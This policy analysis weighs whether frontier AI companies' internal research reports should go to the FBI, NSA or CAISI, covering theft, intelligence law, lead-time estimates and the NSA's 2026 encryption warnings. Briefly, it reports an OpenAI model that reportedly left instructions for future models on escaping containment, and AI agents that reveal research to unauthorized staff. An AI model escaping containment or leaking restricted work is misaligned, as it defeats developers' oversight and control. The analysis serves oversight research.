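The company should call the FBI on the day it discovers the copying. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, and the contractor is probably in the United States. Agents would want the access logs, the outside address and any malicious software. If the company waited for its quarterly report, the intruder could have a head start of nearly three months. Sending the report to the NSA would also add a delay, because the NSA would have to pass the case to the FBI.

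The FBI gives the technical traces to the NSA, whose analysts can compare them with information on the servers, software and habits of known hacking groups. They can also compare them with intercepted communications, in which somebody abroad may have mentioned the company, a project's code name or a delivery of training code. The NSA can freely examine a foreign server and monitor the foreigners who use it, but the government needs a court order to listen to a contractor in California, which the FBI would normally seek.

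A match is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators start with a 20% suspicion that a foreign service was responsible. The NSA would find traces of a real foreign operation 30% of the time, and misleading traces 1% of the time when no foreign service was involved. A match then raises the suspicion to about 88%. Finding nothing lowers it only to about 15%, because the NSA would miss most real operations, so that result should reassure a company only slightly.

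**Attribution.** The company had three suspects: the contractor, someone using the contractor's password, and one of its own AI agents. Intercepts can help with the first two if they were working for a foreign service. Only the company's logs can show whether an AI agent was using the account. This is a realistic possibility because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants may reveal research to staff not authorized to see it.

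Even when the evidence points abroad, analysts have to connect a server to a group and then the group to a government. The September advisory is the best public example of what agencies can add. Anthropic had already named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI in February, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Seven months later the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. They also listed the American models each company had targeted, as Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It isn't public how much of this came from intercepts and how much from the American companies' own records.

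**An agency can warn the company.** If the NSA finds a match, an analyst writes a version of the finding for the company that doesn't reveal how the agency knows. It might list four servers to block and a file name to search for. The FBI or CISA can deliver it.

**Investigation.** The FBI then builds its criminal case. Intercepted communications are of limited use in court because showing them to a jury may reveal their source. In the Ding case, Google detected the copying, reported it and testified, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. That was enough to prove theft, but not a link to a government. The NSA might know of such a link and be unable to use the evidence in court.

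Intelligence is easier to use in actions that don't go before a jury, such as sanctions. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network while Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The counterintelligence argument therefore supports involving both agencies, in different roles. The FBI should receive part (d) first and run the case. The NSA should get the technical traces quickly and search its records, which it can do without being the official recipient of the whole report. Neither agency needs to know what share of the research AI performs to find out who copied the code.

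### The dispute over foreign-born staff

The America First Policy Institute says that foreign nationals make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies, and that perhaps as many as 50% of all researchers there are unvetted Chinese nationals. It considers them a substantial insider threat. This is one side's position, and the 50% figure looks doubtful, since it would make almost every foreign researcher Chinese. "Unvetted" is also open to dispute, since Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

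Some evidence supports the institute's position. Ding is a Chinese national and did steal from Google. California Insider describes another engineer, Gong Chenguang, who received 46 months in prison for stealing missile-detection secrets, in a case allegedly linked to a Chinese talent-recruitment programme. It also quotes Christopher Wray, then FBI director, saying in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case "about every 10 hours". Foreign governments can also threaten employees' relatives back home. Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors might pressure its staff after they join the company.

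But a case that an agency opens may fail in court. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee researcher whom the government had prosecuted for fraud in a crackdown on scientists with ties to China. The judge concluded that Hu had been caught in confusing rules and had not tried to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). In 2024 another judge cleared the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

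A list of foreign thieves is also weak evidence of how risky foreign staff are. If half of all researchers are foreign, about half of the thieves will be foreign even when nationality makes no difference. To show that nationality matters, the institute would need to compare theft rates among foreign and American researchers, and it doesn't. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the engineer charged at OpenAI is a Saudi national, but one untested charge can't supply that comparison either.

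If the companies excluded foreign researchers, they would lose more than half of their research staff by the institute's own count, and some of those people would go to work for foreign competitors. Compartments are a better defence because they limit what any spy can take, including an American who needs money. The dispute still matters for the design of reports, because a counterintelligence agency could use a list of everyone with access to an undisclosed model to screen staff by nationality. If reports included such a list, foreign researchers would have good reason to resist reporting altogether.

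### Routine reports and prompt alerts

Every step in the contractor's case began with an incident. A report within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for critical incidents, is much more useful for responding to an incident than a monthly or quarterly summary.

Routine reports could help an agency set priorities before anything goes wrong. The NSA can't follow every foreign hacking group equally closely, and it would have more reason to watch for attacks on a company that had just made a large advance. The headline scores in part (a) would be enough for that.

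The other use is to help analysts recognise a laboratory's work. An analyst who reads an intercepted message about an unfamiliar training method won't realise that the method came from an American laboratory unless somebody has described it beforehand. This is the strongest counterintelligence case for sending part (c) to the NSA.

A company could get most of the same benefit by sending less. One of RAND's level-four measures is the "canary trap", a false detail planted in a document to trace leaks. The company could give the NSA a list of its code names and planted details. If one of them appeared in an intercept, the agency would know something had leaked and could ask the company which document it came from. The list would fit on half a page, and a thief who stole it would learn nothing about how to train a model.

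### Warnings for people without clearances

Companies gain little from this work unless the agencies share their findings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security, his memo committed the administration to telling American companies about such attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to share information with the government.

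The companies' experience so far seems mixed. Military investigators say they are helping businesses guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

The incentives make one-sided help likely. A warning may expose a source, and the agency will know which analyst approved it. Analysts rarely get blamed for staying silent, because the company never learns what it missed. US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people who face murder or kidnapping, but not people who are about to lose a trade secret.

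AI Frontiers suggests that key staff at some companies might need security clearances. The Cipher Brief piece recommends sharing intelligence through both classified and unclassified channels, and points to the classified briefings that operators of critical infrastructure already receive. Classified briefings help a company's leaders decide how much to spend on security. They are less useful during an attack, because an executive who learns in one that a server is hostile can't simply tell an engineer without a clearance to block it. Clearances normally require US citizenship, so a large share of the researchers can't get them.

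The biggest companies have partly solved this problem by bringing in people with intelligence experience. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and has Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board. Anthropic has hired intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on its national security advisory council. These people know whom to call and can interpret a vague warning. A small startup with one good idea is unlikely to employ anyone like them.

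For most companies, then, an unclassified warning is the only kind that works. The September advisory shows that agencies can write one when they want to. A reporting law could push them to write them more often by setting a deadline for the agency as well as the company. The agency could have ten days, for example, to say whether it had found a match.

### Pooled reports and the agencies' own losses

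A counterintelligence agency can learn more by comparing several companies' reports than by reading each one alone. One strange login from a foreign server may be an accident, but if three companies see strange logins from the same server in the same week, the logins are probably part of a campaign. The agency has to collect the reports in one place to notice this.

The collection is also a more attractive target than any single report. In RAND's scheme, even the most capable states mount only a handful of billion-dollar operations. An archive of unpublished methods from five leading developers might well justify such an operation, though one company's files would not. A recipient could avoid most of this danger by pooling only the traces of intrusions, which lose much of their value to a thief once the companies have blocked the servers involved.

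A valuable store of secrets can leak, as the NSA's did. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the agency. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept secret for its own use. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack. The White House later estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The US government has never publicly explained how the tools got out.

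Insiders have caused other large losses. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave a vast number of secret documents to journalists in 2013. Another contractor, Harold Martin, took home about 50 terabytes of government data over two decades before the FBI noticed. Both had clearances and worked in the kind of protected buildings that RAND includes in its highest security levels.

Civilian agencies have lost a lot of information too, mostly to outside hackers. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment records, disclosed that intruders had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people. By 2019 the government had moved those checks to the Defense Department. In 2020 Russian hackers got into the Commerce and Treasury departments through a software supplier, SolarWinds. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs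 CAISI. AI Frontiers also notes that in July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

Foreign hackers seem to have found civilian networks easier to breach, since these are usually connected to the internet, so a classified system is probably the safer place for part (c). But security agencies disclose less about their losses, so a count of known breaches makes them look more secure than they are. When the NSA lost control of its tools, the victims included hospitals and shipping companies that had never dealt with the agency.

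The nearest precedent for an archive of companies' weaknesses is the CISA system that held chemical plants' confidential security plans and vulnerability assessments. Hackers broke into it in January 2024. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the files, but it had to warn the companies that somebody might have read them.

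## Comparing reports with foreign programmes and testing what they claim

A security agency could also use the sample report to estimate how far the company is ahead of its foreign competitors, which agencies are well placed to do. It could try to check whether the report is true, but agencies are poorly placed for much of that work.

### How an analyst measures a lead

In part (a), the company reports that its undisclosed model completes 71% of an in-house set of software tasks. An analyst cannot use that figure alone to compare the company with foreign laboratories, because their models have never taken the test. The analyst first needs a test that models from both sides have taken. CAISI can run one on any Chinese model that the public can download. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI has already published an evaluation of China's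 DeepSeek.

Foreign internal models are harder to assess. Comparing an undisclosed American model with a public Chinese one could overstate the American lead, because the Chinese company may have a better model in-house. Only intelligence collection can establish whether it does. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI collect information on Chinese laboratory executives, research leads, computer systems and chip companies. An intercepted message might contain a test score, and a supplier's records might show how much computing power a laboratory has.

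The analyst then looks up when the American company's models reached that score. If it is now June and they reached it last December, the lead is six months. If the intercepted message is three months old, the true lead is probably shorter, since the foreign laboratory has kept working.

### A lead that grows without appearing to

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Let one point be the progress that the American company made in a month two years ago. Today it is six points ahead of a foreign laboratory. Until now both have gained one point a month. From today the company gains 2.2 points a month, the speed-up in part (b), and the foreign laboratory still gains one. (In the sample report the speed-up built up over two years, but a sudden start keeps the arithmetic simple.)

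After six months the company has gained 13.2 points and the foreign laboratory six, so the gap has grown from six points to 13.2. At its own pace, the foreign laboratory would need 13.2 months to reach the company's current level. By that measure the lead has more than doubled.

But an analyst who asks how long ago the company was where the foreign laboratory is now will still get six months, because the foreign laboratory has only just reached the level at which the company started speeding up. After a year, this backward-looking measure has risen to about nine months, while the catch-up time is more than twenty months. A government that relied on past scores would therefore notice the change late, which is a good reason to want part (b) as well as part (a).

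If the gap today is *g* points, and each month the company gains *c* points and the foreign laboratory gains *f*, the catch-up time after *t* months is (*g* + (*c* − *f*) × *t*) / *f*. An analyst would not know any of these inputs exactly, so the table varies them one at a time and then all together.

| Uncertain input | Range | Catch-up time after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap today | 3 to 9 points | 10 to 16 months |
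| Company's speed | 1.5 to 3 points a month | 9 to 18 months |
| Foreign laboratory's speed | 0.8 to 1.8 points a month | 5 to 18 months |
| All three | As above | Under 1 month to 28 months |

The last row combines the most extreme values, which are unlikely to occur together. Even so, an official who hears "thirteen months" without a range learns very little.

The foreign laboratory's speed matters most here, and no American company can report it. If intelligence narrowed that speed to between 0.9 and 1.2 points a month, the catch-up time would be between 10 and 15 months. The two speeds also aren't independent, because a laboratory that copies American models will speed up when those models improve. An American company's fast progress may therefore be helping its competitor move faster too.

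### What a theft would be worth

By the same arithmetic, a foreign laboratory that stole the company's best model after six months would save roughly 13 months of work.

The training method in part (c) cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had been halving the requirement about every eight months, so the company's discovery is worth nearly 13 months of ordinary progress in methods. It could be worth more to a laboratory short of chips. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, put the US share of the world's computing power at 74.4%.

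The theft would be worth much less if the foreign laboratory already had the method. Only somebody who can see both part (c) and the foreign intelligence would find out whether it did. If so, the company could stop spending money to protect a secret that its main competitor already knows.

Estimates like these also have a political use, since a small lead is an argument for a bigger budget and against any slowdown. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, US intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The episode supports both sides of the present argument, because secret collection corrected the mistake, but a military service with an interest in the answer had made it.

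### Whether the NSA or CAISI could check a report

To check part (a), an evaluator has to rerun the model, preferably on tasks the company has never seen. This takes computing power and time. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators have to try many setups to find a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed.

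Part (b) requires access to the company's records. To test the claim that AI led 40% of the work, an evaluator could draw a random sample of finished projects, read the logs and decide whether AI led each one. Testing the claimed 2.2-fold speed-up would take longer, since METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data to produce a similar estimate.

The public figures on the two agencies are thin, especially for the NSA.

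- **Staff.** The NSA keeps the size of its workforce secret, though Defense One (2025) cites a Maryland state fact sheet that put it at 39,000. There is no public headcount for its AI Security Center, or a current one for CAISI. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty.
- **Budget.** CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million for 2026 by including part of a loan. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out a request to Congress for $28 million in 2027. The NSA's budget is secret. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that its strategic intelligence work comes under the National Intelligence Program,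 and the government publishes only a total for that programme. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents that Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had requested $10.8 billion, roughly a thousand times CAISI's allocation today.
- **Computing power.** Neither agency publishes a figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of chips on classified cloud networks was hampering the NSA and the CIA in testing and using the newest models. CAISI probably has much less. Even the Institute for Progress's proposed $84 million budget would leave it less than $6 million for computing.
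- **Secure facilities.** The NSA has its own classified buildings and networks. There is no public inventory of CAISI's classified space, and the Institute for Progress expects it to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with departments that already have the expertise.
- **Experience with new models.** By May 2026 CAISI had evaluated models before release more than 40 times, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, and some of those models had still not come out. It has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The NSA publishes no comparable count. Both agencies had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, as Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported.

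Both have also had problems over the past couple of years. According to ABC News, CAISI lost one director within days in April 2026 and the next after a few months, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports that it had been ordered to stop. If a civilian recipient publishes nothing, there is much less reason to prefer it to a secret one.

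The NSA went almost a year without permanent leadership and lost thousands of career staff, according to The Record. More staff may leave, as *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) describes mounting retirement pressure. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a planned overhaul would create five mission centres, including new ones for AI, China and cyber operations. Estimating a Chinese laboratory's progress would presumably require staff from at least two of them.

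The NSA is the richer agency and could afford to hire a good evaluation team if it made this a priority. But most of its 39,000 people do work unrelated to checking a company's research figures.

### Codebreaking skill and AI research

NSA staff are well qualified to check the sample report's claim that the model took over a simulated network in 9 of 20 attempts. They know what a realistic network looks like, and it is usually clear whether an attack succeeded.

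Research automation rarely has such a clear result. Suppose a model proposes twelve experiments, a scientist picks two, and the model runs them and writes up the findings. Whether AI "led" that project depends on how hard the choice was, and judging that takes experience in AI research. Fist and colleagues cite an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23% in similar time. An evaluator would want to know whether the problem happened to suit the models, and expertise in encryption would be little help in judging that.

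The same goes for misaligned behaviour, where a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. Fist and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that, during a hacking test, reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment. An NSA specialist could judge whether the instructions would work. Whether the model would do the same outside a test depends on its training, and even AI researchers find that question hard to answer.

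NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page claims decades of expertise in AI. It describes the centre's work as defence against digital attacks, theft and damage, although it defines the field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which sounds as though it covers misalignment.

Independent evaluators have done more on research automation. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need, and how fast a company's models are improving. Fist and colleagues suggest also measuring how often people review the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Any kind of recipient could ask for these measurements.

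CAISI is closer to this work than the NSA is, but its public record is mostly about other dangers. Its 2027 budget request covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. The company Scale recently built DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). So CAISI is better suited than the NSA to check parts (a) and (b), but it would probably need outside help with part (b). Egan and colleagues note that most of the technical expertise is still in a handful of companies.

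### Why the NSA can't simply look

The NSA can check a foreign laboratory's claims by reading its internal messages, but rapid research progress alone doesn't give the agency legal grounds to do the same to a laboratory in the United States.

The main rules come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. Intelligence agencies may collect, keep or share information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, except companies that a foreign government directs and controls. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both qualify.

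The procedures do allow agencies to collect foreign intelligence, which the order defines as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads doesn't fit that definition. The order also bars agencies such as the NSA from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order for wiretaps in the United States, and the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

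Agencies may use public information, and they may collect information with the consent of the person concerned. A company's voluntary report is therefore a lawful way for the NSA to learn about undisclosed models. Under the Defense Department's manual for its intelligence agencies, information counts as collected as soon as an agency receives it, even if somebody volunteered it, so the NSA would have to apply its rules on Americans' information to the sample report upon receipt.

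The company can consent to sharing its own information, but it can't consent for the contractor in part (d), who is probably a US person too. The NSA would need another ground for collecting the contractor's name, such as evidence that the contractor works for a foreign service. It would be safer to leave the name out of the report and give it only to the FBI.

If Congress made reports compulsory, their legal basis would be the new law rather than consent. Congress would then have to specify whether the NSA could use the reports for intelligence work or only for the law's purpose.

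This is a strong argument for having companies report, because the government has few other lawful ways to learn what they do internally. But it isn't a reason to prefer the NSA to CAISI. CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, so the order's limits on intelligence collection don't apply to it, and it can question companies directly, though they can refuse to answer.

### Sending the intelligence to a civilian analyst

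The NSA could send its intelligence on foreign laboratories to a CAISI analyst with a security clearance, who would compare it with the company's report, instead of making the comparison itself. To calculate the lead time, the analyst needs only the foreign laboratory's latest scores and its speed, with a range for each, which the NSA could put in a paragraph.

To protect its sources, the NSA might not tell the civilian analyst how it knows the foreign laboratory's speed. The analyst then couldn't tell whether the estimate came from chip records or from one boastful email, a serious loss because that speed is the most important number in the example. The NSA also usually replaces an American company's name in its reports with a phrase such as "a US company". An analyst who wanted to know which company a Chinese laboratory was copying would have to request the name and wait for an answer.

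An analyst inside the NSA can also ask colleagues to look for a missing fact, which would be harder for an analyst at CAISI. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI could actively influence what the intelligence agencies collect if it had $84 million a year, but would have little capacity to do so with $26 million.

The agencies would also have to cooperate. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (Nextgov/FCW, May 2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. An agency that wants to do the evaluations itself has little reason to help a rival agency improve its analysis.

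Officials could reduce all of these losses with clearances, deadlines and regular meetings. The training method in part (c) is a harder case, because only someone who already knows the method will recognise it in raw intercepts. Fist and colleagues want analysts of Chinese technology at several intelligence agencies to have access to raw intelligence, but CAISI isn't among the agencies they list. To recognise the method in intercepts, a few people at the NSA would need to read a description of it, but not the rest of the report.

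## How the NSA handled the 2026 encryption findings

Part (c) of the sample report could have described a weakness in a widely used form of encryption. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the government that they had found such weaknesses. Their researchers discovered them separately while testing unreleased models, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. No other public case comes as close to showing how a security agency treats the results of a company's internal research.

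The companies found the weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Most of that cryptography relies on the difficulty of either factoring large numbers, as RSA does, or solving a problem about points on elliptic curves. Both are extremely hard for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could solve them. Although nobody has built one, governments were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, because of this threat, and the new findings gave them another reason to hurry.

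### From private talks to public warnings

Official documents cover the public part of the story, which began on 2 December. Almost everything about the months before comes from reporters' anonymous sources. The main accounts are VandeHei's Axios story, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026); a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026); and a New York Times report, which Faisal summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

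| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Trump signs Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography | Official document |
| Summer | Companies and officials begin private talks about AI and encryption | Unnamed sources (VandeHei) |
| 1 October | The NSA announces new post-quantum measures for classified and military systems | Official document |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research at the NSA's request | One unnamed source (Geo News) |
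| November | Google brings similar research almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources (Geo News) |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate results on lattice cryptography; The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | Company papers; press report |
| 2 December | The NSA issues a warning alone and another with two civilian offices | Official documents |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for the pauses | Unnamed sources (Faisal) |
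| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Company statement |
| 6 December | Axios describes wider NSA scrutiny of models; Reuters reports proposed restrictions | Unnamed sources |

VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause, partly because they feared that China would steal the work. According to Faisal, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

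VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, while Reuters' sources say that all three paused. Anthropic published its lattice papers during its reported pause. It may have finished that work earlier, or the pause may have covered only some kinds of research. Nobody has publicly explained the timing.

Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed the request to slow down, but it very probably happened. Several news organisations reported it, and nobody has publicly denied it. The anonymous reporting was also right about another part of the story. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies' joint statement confirmed what the Financial Times had reported two days earlier about who found the weaknesses. The statement also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate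 research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which the companies would have had little reason to include if nobody had asked them to slow down.

### Two notices with different tones

In a notice dated 2 December, the NSA told the people who run the government's classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the text, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces, the agency described the companies' discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

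On the same day, the NSA issued a second notice with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber office. In that notice, officials judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

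An attack could break an encryption scheme by cryptographers' standards and still be too slow to use. The best publicly known attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose, **with invented numbers**, that a model finds an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the new attack is about 270 million times faster. But a machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key. If somebody later improved the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need about two weeks.

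A shop that takes card payments could tolerate the first attack for a while, but a spy agency had to take it more seriously because some of its secrets must last for decades and, as the NSA warned, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Officials could have explained this publicly without revealing any method. Instead, readers had to work out for themselves how a significant threat could be neither immediate nor widespread.

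### What officials and companies withheld

No official has named an affected algorithm. Johnson (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that neither the companies nor the government would specify whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' statement that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses.

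On 1 October, the NSA gave quantum computing as the reason for its new measures, as the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* had in June. If VandeHei is right that the private talks began in summer, the NSA probably knew by October that AI was another reason to hurry, which would make its public explanation true but incomplete. A company that planned its upgrade around forecasts of quantum computers could have concluded that it had years to spare.

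NIST, the civilian agency that writes the federal cryptography standards, told the public even less. It also runs CAISI, which according to VandeHei had known about the companies' progress. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes NIST's statement of 3 December as short and thin on detail. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring its older standards, but it didn't seem to address the secret findings. Soghoian found the NSA the most useful source of technical information, despite writing that much of the field regards it as a malicious actor.

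Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, in guidance attached to its notice, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency doesn't currently approve any of those methods for classified systems, but it didn't call them broken. It also suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap.

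Outsiders searched the list for clues to the secret finding. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred that it might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of those curves, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed receiving a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. None of this establishes what the models found. Giving useful advice while keeping the finding secret is hard because attackers can use a list of what to replace to decide where to look.

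Johnson describes a vacuum that filled with speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Experts who knew more could not correct the speculation because, as Soghoian understands it, they had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

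Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. By 5 December a US official was assuring Axios that nobody was emptying bank accounts and that there was no reason to stockpile food. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) calls the week's warnings a "chaotic rollout" and describes the joint statement as an effort to avoid another.

### The lattice results as a comparison

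Two days before the warnings, Anthropic had published a different set of results, on lattice cryptography. This kind of cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the main post-quantum standards use it. One of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A computer program called Lean has checked the proofs.

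Before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel concluded that the attack does not break the new standards, though it expects the attack to improve. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but do not affect today's systems. Readers with the relevant training could check the published papers and dispute these conclusions.

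The two cases differed in ways unrelated to who received the findings, so they don't show that openness worked and secrecy failed.

- **Danger.** The lattice attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use the published papers yet. The secret findings concern algorithms that people use now. Under the June order, agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, so publishing a usable method could expose those systems for years. A responsible civilian recipient would have kept the method secret too.
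- **Government access.** Officials saw the lattice results before the public did, and Anthropic still published them. Telling the government about a finding doesn't automatically make it secret.
- **Confusion.** Open publication didn't prevent it. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash against Anthropic's announcement among security specialists. Rumours had already spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem with implications for encryption, and many people then confused the lattice papers with the secret findings.

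Of these differences, the lack of an independent panel was the easiest for officials to fix. The NSA did brief Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and also saw no immediate threat. His opinion counts as evidence, but the centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart and close partner. A panel of independent cryptographers could have studied the method in confidence and published a judgment of its severity. Banks and software makers would then have had a better idea of how fast to act, and attackers would have learned little more than they could already infer from the NSA's guidance.

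### A "secret regulatory regime"

VandeHei also claims more broadly that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has supposedly rejected or pulled back several models. "In some ways, it's like a secret regulatory regime," VandeHei writes.

If this is accurate, the system under Executive Order 14409 is considerably less voluntary than it looks. Officials may not need the power to require a licence if a company expects trouble for refusing a request, as Anthropic might after the Commerce Department's restrictions in June.

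The claim is hard to check from the story because VandeHei gives no names, dates or reasons for the rejected models and doesn't explain what "rejected" means. It could mean that the NSA asked a company to delay a release, that a company withdrew a model after poor test results, or that an agency decided not to buy it. VandeHei may even be counting the June restrictions, although Commerce imposed those publicly and the models were already on sale.

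VandeHei also makes the doubtful claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test top models and handle an encryption crisis. It may well be the only one that could handle such a crisis, but CAISI also tests top models before release. VandeHei, who ends by praising the government's approach as smart and proactive, seems to have spoken mainly to people who favour the NSA's role.

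### What the NSA added

The NSA's expertise is the best argument in its favour. Cryptography is half of its job, and Soghoian notes that it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. When a company reported an unfamiliar attack, the agency had people who could understand it. It also had a remedy ready, because the post-quantum standards already existed and its own programme for adopting them had a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call for faster upgrades the day it appeared.

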